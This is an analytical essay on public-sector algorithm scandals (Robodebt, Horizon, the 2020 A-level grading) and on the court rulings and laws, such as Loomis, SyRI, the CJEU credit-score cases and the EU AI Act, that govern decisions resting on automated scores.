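From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It did not use machine learning. Payments depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records gave only yearly totals. The Department of Human Services spread each total evenly over the year, compared the result with what the person had reported, and charged them for any difference in benefit. Peter Whiteford, an expert on social policy, had warned against this in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

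Suppose a student earns nothing for half a year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights studying | 13 fortnights working |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
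| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | No claim |

She owes nothing, but averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for A$3,900. The method is accurate only for people with steady pay. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford points out that steady pay was never likely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

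A clerk with the student's payslips could have found this mistake in minutes. The department had the power to ask her employer for them, but it left the student to find them herself, and the scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. If she could not produce the payslips, the department kept the averaged figure.

People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal struck down averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. That tier did not publish its decisions and the department did not appeal them to a higher tier, so each victory helped only the person who had appealed. The publicity requirement is meant to prevent this by letting the next person who receives a bill find the earlier, correct rulings.

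Australia's Robodebt scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The government stopped basing debts on income averaging alone three years later, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, published by Mortgage Business.

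A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that income averaging did not comply with the law. *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, in The Standard, reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions. According to SBS, the commissioner thought individual compensation too complex to organise and suggested higher welfare payments for everyone instead.

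Victims got more from the courts. In 2021 a judge approved a class-action settlement of A$112 million, on top of about A$750 million in refunds. In September 2025, after the commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

No survey seems to isolate Robodebt's effect on public trust. General polls would be a poor guide, because trust in Australia's federal government rose sharply with the pandemic in early 2020, a few months after the scheme ended.

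### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon recorded, but some of these shortfalls did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences on the basis of Horizon's records.

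Before 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Courts there now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing by researchers published on Bentham's Gaze, points out that this makes such evidence hard to dispute, since the person disputing it must show why the computer should not be believed. A subpostmaster saw only her own screen, while Fujitsu held the error logs and could change branch accounts remotely.

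The presumption that a computer was working properly is usually correct, but it doesn't tell a court how often a shortfall means theft. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts weekly, and the software wrongly shows a shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If another 100 subpostmasters steal that year, about a third of all those with a shortfall are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

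Subpostmasters who called the Post Office's helpline often heard that nobody else was having problems. Some asked in court for records that might have cleared them but did not get them. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, but the Post Office did not tell the people it had convicted. The truth came out mainly because 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls.

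Appeal judges began quashing convictions in groups, and in 2024 Parliament cancelled most of the rest by statute. The state has paid more than £1 billion in compensation. In July 2026, the welfare department had still not finished reviewing its separate prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, which the Post Office had supported, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

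Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* accepts that Horizon exposed the presumption's limitations. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) reports that the ministry asked for evidence over 12 weeks from January 2025. A minister later said the work was moving towards a "logical conclusion", but the presumption was still in force in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, discussing a plan to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. He called leaving the presumption in place an "absurdity" and asked the government to change the civil rules too. The civil rules matter because the Post Office also sued subpostmasters for money.

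Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to reports that the courts service in England and Wales covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to disappear or be overwritten.

No survey seems to measure how far Horizon reduced trust in the courts. Public anger peaked in January 2024, when a television drama told the story, more than four years after the High Court's judgment. The Post Office had deserved less trust than it received for about two decades before that, but its perceived legitimacy did not change until people noticed the injustice.

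### England's A-level grades

The pandemic forced the cancellation of A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, in summer 2020. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject, but their estimates were much higher than previous years' results. Ministers had told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades broadly in line with the past. It therefore used a statistical formula, which Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) sets out in steps:

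1. Take the grades that the school's students received in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust them if this year's students had better or worse earlier exam results than those students.
3. Hand out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 30 maths students, a tenth of its past students got an A, and this year's group had similar earlier results. The formula gives the school three As, which go to the top three students. The fourth gets a B at best, however good she is. A school also could not benefit from having improved. Ofqual said that results at most schools went up and down too unpredictably for it to project a trend. In very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates because there were too few past results. This helped private schools, which had more such classes.

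The Royal Statistical Society offered two outside experts to examine the method before it affected anyone, but rejected a confidentiality agreement that it thought would stop them from commenting publicly. Critics still raised the central problem, warning in correspondence published by Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) that the system would judge students on their school's past results instead of individual merit. Before results day, Ofqual assured schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it had chosen the approach that gave "the fairest and most accurate results possible". Students who disagreed with their grades could not appeal to the exam board themselves. They had to persuade their school to appeal, and the grounds were narrow.

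The results came out on 13 August, and almost 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and on 17 August the government gave every student the higher of the two grades. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and universities suddenly had to find room for thousands of extra students. The head of Ofqual resigned. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the formula had done what ministers asked for. Keeping overall results level while teachers' estimates rose meant giving some students lower grades than their teachers thought they deserved.

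Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) shows that the formula's changes to teachers' estimates were similar across social groups, though somewhat larger for better-off students at the top grades. The common belief that it marked poorer students down most is therefore only partly right. But fairness on average did not help an excellent student at a weak school who lost a grade because of how other students had performed there in earlier years. Lawmakers might accept that kind of reasoning for distributing money between schools, but an exam grade is supposed to describe the student.

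Later surveys cannot cleanly measure the damage to confidence in A-levels, because exams did not take place in 2021 either and teachers set the grades again.

### How much of the harm came from AI

Robodebt used simple division, Horizon was accounting software with bugs, and the A-level system was a formula that a patient reader could follow. Opacity in Danaher's sense was a serious problem only in the Dutch case, and even there Amnesty calls the risk model a "small but important" part of the scandal. If the model had flagged only applications that contained errors, officials would still have reclaimed €10,000 from a parent who had forgotten to sign a form.

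The long-running cases are alike mainly in how the institutions treated people. Each institution made the accused prove that the software or the accusation was wrong, while it or its supplier held much of the evidence. The institutions also treated each complaint as isolated. An unexplained shortfall that looks like theft when one subpostmaster reports it looks like a software fault when 500 do, and only the Post Office was in a position to count the reports. In *Post Office scandal and the childcare benefit scandal* (2025), an interview for the University of Amsterdam, a scholar adds that officials in both countries were dismissive and sometimes aggressive towards the people they accused.

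The A-level case ended quickly partly because hundreds of thousands of students received their grades on the same morning and could compare them at once. Many also had parents and teachers who knew how to complain, and the teachers' estimates provided a ready alternative. The quality of the formula had little to do with it. Welfare recipients, by contrast, receive their letters individually, and many assume that the mistake is their own.

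AI still makes a difference. Whiteford needed only a description of the averaging method to see what was wrong with it, and engineers could eventually trace Horizon's bugs. A neural network that wrongly flags a parent may contain no identifiable bug, so a presumption that the machine works would be even harder to rebut. AI also makes it easier to accuse large numbers of people on grounds that look specific to each person. But a regulator could also use AI to search thousands of complaints for the same story, which the Post Office failed to do.

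### Algorithms that kept public acceptance

In 2017 New Jersey almost abolished cash bail and began giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, the same score that researchers tested in Dane County and Utah. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. The state judiciary reported that the share of released defendants charged with a new serious offence was 12.7% in 2014 and 13.7% in 2017, while attendance at court hearings fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. The bail industry challenged the reform in court and lost, and the system remains in use.

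The score can hardly explain this, since it did not make the judge in Dane County more accurate. The procedure around it was very different from those in the scandals. Voters had approved the constitutional change that the reform needed. To hold someone, a prosecutor must request a hearing, where the defendant has a lawyer, and present clear and convincing evidence. The defendant can appeal quickly. The judiciary also publishes its results, including unflattering ones, such as the finding that Black defendants still made up more than half of the jail population.

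American hospitals also use a formula to decide who is offered a donated kidney. The network that runs the system spent about ten years developing the version it introduced in 2014. It published simulations of who would gain and lose, held public consultations, and dropped an early proposal that would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients who lose out may die waiting, but doctors and patients have continued to cooperate with the system. Nobody who runs it earns more by refusing someone a kidney, whereas the Dutch tax authority had to recover money to justify its methods.

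Even so, the network was slow to correct a serious fault. Hospitals had long estimated kidney function with an equation that adjusted for race, which delayed many Black patients' access to the waiting list. After years of criticism, the network banned the equation in 2022 and then ordered hospitals to give those patients credit for the time they had lost. In Britain, a formula for allocating livers has faced complaints that younger patients wait too long, because it counts only the benefit expected over five years. So allocating organs by formula does not guarantee acceptance, and in both countries "acceptance" means that people kept using the system, not that a survey found they trusted it.

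### The cases nobody investigates

Parliaments set up inquiries into disasters but seldom into software that seems to work, so it is risky to draw general lessons from scandals. Suppose a government runs 200 algorithms, and 160 of them don't let people see the evidence against them. Ten systems end in scandal, all of them among the 160. This is weak evidence that secrecy causes scandals, because the other 150 secret systems caused none, and all ten scandals would fall among the secret systems about one time in ten even if secrecy made no difference. The case against secrecy and reversed burdens of proof therefore rests more on evidence of how they did harm in each scandal than on the number of scandals.

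The successes are a selected group too, since New Jersey and the kidney network are well known partly because they published so much. Some systems that attract little attention are failures nobody has discovered. In 2008 Horizon would have looked like a success, with nine years in service and a long series of convictions that courts had upheld. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch privacy regulator thought "very little has changed" since the benefits scandal, and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms.

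Governments could get better evidence by auditing a random sample of the systems they use, including those that have attracted no complaints. Auditors would need to contact some of the people affected and check their cases using the original documents, because few complaints may only mean that people did not know they could complain.

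## Law: what is required of decisions that rest on algorithms

English courts presumed that Horizon worked properly and left subpostmasters to show otherwise. Courts elsewhere have had to decide what people are owed when a public body or company judges them by a score they cannot check. Their rulings show which uses of algorithms legal systems have accepted, and why, though they do not settle whether an institution deserves to be obeyed. The courts disagree most about how much it matters that a human formally made the decision.

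### A secret risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him at high risk of reoffending on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores when refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

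Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept secret how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because he could not test their accuracy. He also objected that they described groups rather than him, and that they took account of gender. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he had seen the same report as the judge and could correct any mistakes in its 21 answers about his record. He still could not check how the program used those answers.

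The court still barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can safely live under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include the score must also warn judges that the weighting of its factors is secret, that nobody has validated the scores for Wisconsin's population, and that the scores may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often.

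These limits constrain judges less than they appear to. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score of eight out of ten may be too high, but not by how much. In a close case, any factor that influences the judge can decide the outcome, so on a strict reading a judge may use the score only when it makes no difference. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Yet at sentencing he had listed the risk scores among his three reasons for refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. He may have been right about the sentence, but Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggests that judges are bad at identifying what influenced them.

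Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, over her objection.

### Scores that nobody could verify

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings using secret code, and the district did not check them. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

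In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether teachers had a fair chance to show that an algorithmic score was wrong before losing their jobs over it. Neither the teachers nor their expert, who had much more access to the code than they did, could reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's score, so nobody could verify a single score without the data behind all of them. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had been dismissed for drug use. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the controllers could not have their urine samples retested.

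The district replied that due process could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but thought the remedy was to scrap the policy instead. The district also argued that a score was only one factor that an officer hearing a teacher's case might consider. Given the district's targets, Smith wrote, "it beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score.

Smith decided only that the teachers' claim of an unfair procedure could go to trial, and he rejected their other claims. He held that a government may use a "blunt" tool, so the district did not have to show that the scores measured good teaching well. Education Week (2017) reports that the parties settled in October 2017, before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard Smith had set.

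A Dutch court rejected the law behind SyRI (System Risk Indication), which let government bodies combine up to 17 categories of data to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. SyRI was separate from the model in the childcare benefits scandal. People who scored above a threshold could be the subject of a risk report, which officials could keep for two years without telling them. The government kept the model secret because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. Civil rights groups argued that this breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and permits only necessary and proportionate interference.

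The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud could in principle justify a system like SyRI, but found a breach because nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. In its defence, the government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but because of the secrecy the judges could not tell whether that was true. They also could not tell whether the system treated poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud, which was a serious concern because the government had used it only in what it called problem districts.

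Officials checked for false positives before they issued a report, and nobody could impose a penalty based on a report alone. The judges found this human check insufficient because the public could not learn how officials made the final selection. They also held that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. They left room for the government to keep some information secret, since other legal safeguards might have compensated for the lack of insight into the model.

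### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

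The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has made it harder for institutions to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having someone sign each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score, but it told her only the score and broadly how it calculated scores. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

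The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) holds that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a person's credit score, the calculation is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

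The Wisconsin court accepted a judge's assurance that the score had not mattered, while the CJEU relied on how lenders usually behaved. Smith and the Dutch judges also looked beyond the human's formal role. Loomis's case is different because a judge gives reasons in open court and a bank usually does not. The Wisconsin approach also has a practical argument in its favour, since if any mention of a score could void a sentence, judges might stop mentioning scores but keep reading them. Still, an institution's pattern of decisions seems better evidence of what determines them than an official's word.

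That pattern can also be misread. A bank that refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores may be following the score, or it might have refused most of them anyway because of their debts. A better test is to hide the score in randomly chosen cases. Researchers did this in Dane County and found that the judge did not rely heavily on the score.

### The explanation people can demand

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the order. Another court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved"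 requires.

The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. It could not refuse on the ground that its system was too complicated.

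The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, and a counterfactual may not be enough for that. It can help the customer check whether the company recorded her income correctly but, as Pamuk argued, she has to take the rest on trust.

A company could ask a language model why it rejected someone and forward the model's fluent reply. That reply would not meet the CJEU's "actually applied" standard if it did not describe what produced the result, and experiments on models' stated reasoning suggest that such replies often do not describe this.

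Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company must show such information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This seems better than accepting the secrecy, as Wisconsin did. It also means a useful system might stay in use, whereas Smith's remedy was to abandon the policy.

### Reasons for agency decisions in the United States

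American agencies must give the public reasons for their decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it with new ones later.

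Courts usually do not question officials about how they reached a decision. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the reason was contrived. If an agency chose a safety limit and then had Gemini write a justification, a court could reject that justification on similar grounds if the records came out.

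A 2026 ruling on humanities grants shows how such evidence can emerge. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Its acting chairman told recipients that the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. But staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. One staff member testified that he had not defined the term for ChatGPT and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald reports.

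Judge Colleen McMahon permanently blocked the humanities grant cancellations. She found that they violated free speech and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The SDNY Blog reports that, despite the agency's letters, she found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to cancel, though they had no legal power over them. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated* adds that she refused to accept the use of ChatGPT as an excuse.

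The opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) also records the argument that cancelling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary and capricious. But the violations in these accounts are constitutional, and the government would have committed them even if staff had sorted the grants by hand. So the ruling is good evidence that the law does not allow an official's signature to hide who made a decision, but weak evidence about how well an agency must understand its software.

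### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Those uses include deciding who gets public benefits, assessing people's credit, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

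This is more demanding than a signature, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, and the controlled tests showed how often overseers miss them. Article 86 may help people more, because it gives anyone significantly affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human really made the decision.

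The Act exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" and do not materially influence the decision, unless they profile people. Software for summarising court files could arguably qualify, but not if judges relied on the summaries instead of the files.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, credit and courts, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until the duties apply, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

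### Machine-generated evidence

In American federal courts, a party who calls an expert witness must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This test, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, does not cover a program's output when a party submits it without an expert. In August 2025, the judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same test to that output, except for the readings of simple scientific instruments.

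Rule 707 would be nearly the opposite of the English presumption that computers work. If it had governed the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office would probably have had to show that the software was reliable before using its records. But it would not have helped Loomis, even in a federal court, because rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted this when he argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence. The proposal also covers only what parties submit, so it would not restrict a judge who consults a chatbot.

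By November 2026 the project had stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were moving towards shelving it because of the burden on litigants, slow rule-making and disagreement about how to define AI. The concern about burden is fair, since a broad definition could force someone to pay an expert to defend a routine calculation. But without a rule, the burden falls on the person challenging the machine's output, who usually knows less about it than the party relying on it.

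### When nobody can follow the reasoning

If an institution's staff could check an AI system's work given enough time, the institution can meet all these requirements by giving them that time. Meeting the requirements is harder when people can test the system's results but cannot follow its reasoning, and harder still when they can do neither. The table shows which requirements an institution could still meet.

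| Requirement | Results can be tested | Results cannot be tested |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives independent reasons (Loomis) | Yes | Yes |
| People can verify the calculation (Houston) | Yes, with enough data and code to rerun it | Yes, with enough data and code to rerun it |
| Outsiders can verify the model and its validation (SyRI) | Partly, through tests for accuracy and bias | Only if other safeguards compensate |
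| The explanation describes the procedure actually applied (Dun & Bradstreet) | Partly, by showing how other data change the result | Partly, by showing how other data change the result |
| A human can oversee the system effectively (AI Act) | Yes, if she knows where it tends to fail | Only by judging the case herself |
| The agency connects facts to its choice (US law) | Yes, if the system's accuracy is a relevant reason | Only with reasons of its own |
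| The evidence comes from a reliable method (Rule 707) | Yes, with a good track record | No |

In the Houston case, Smith used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had correctly calculated a score by its own method. A district could meet his requirement with a neural network that nobody understands, as long as teachers could rerun it on the right data. They would learn whether the district had miscalculated the score, but not whether a low score meant bad teaching.

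Counterfactuals cannot show whether a result should depend on someone's income. For a credit score, later repayments provide some evidence, but no similar evidence exists for the length of a prison sentence, so a court has to rely on the judge's own reasons.

The Loomis requirement is the easiest to satisfy, whether properly or only superficially, because an institution can always provide human reasons. An appeal court will seldom notice that a judge anchored on a score, but a court system could measure the score's influence by comparing sentences given with and without it.
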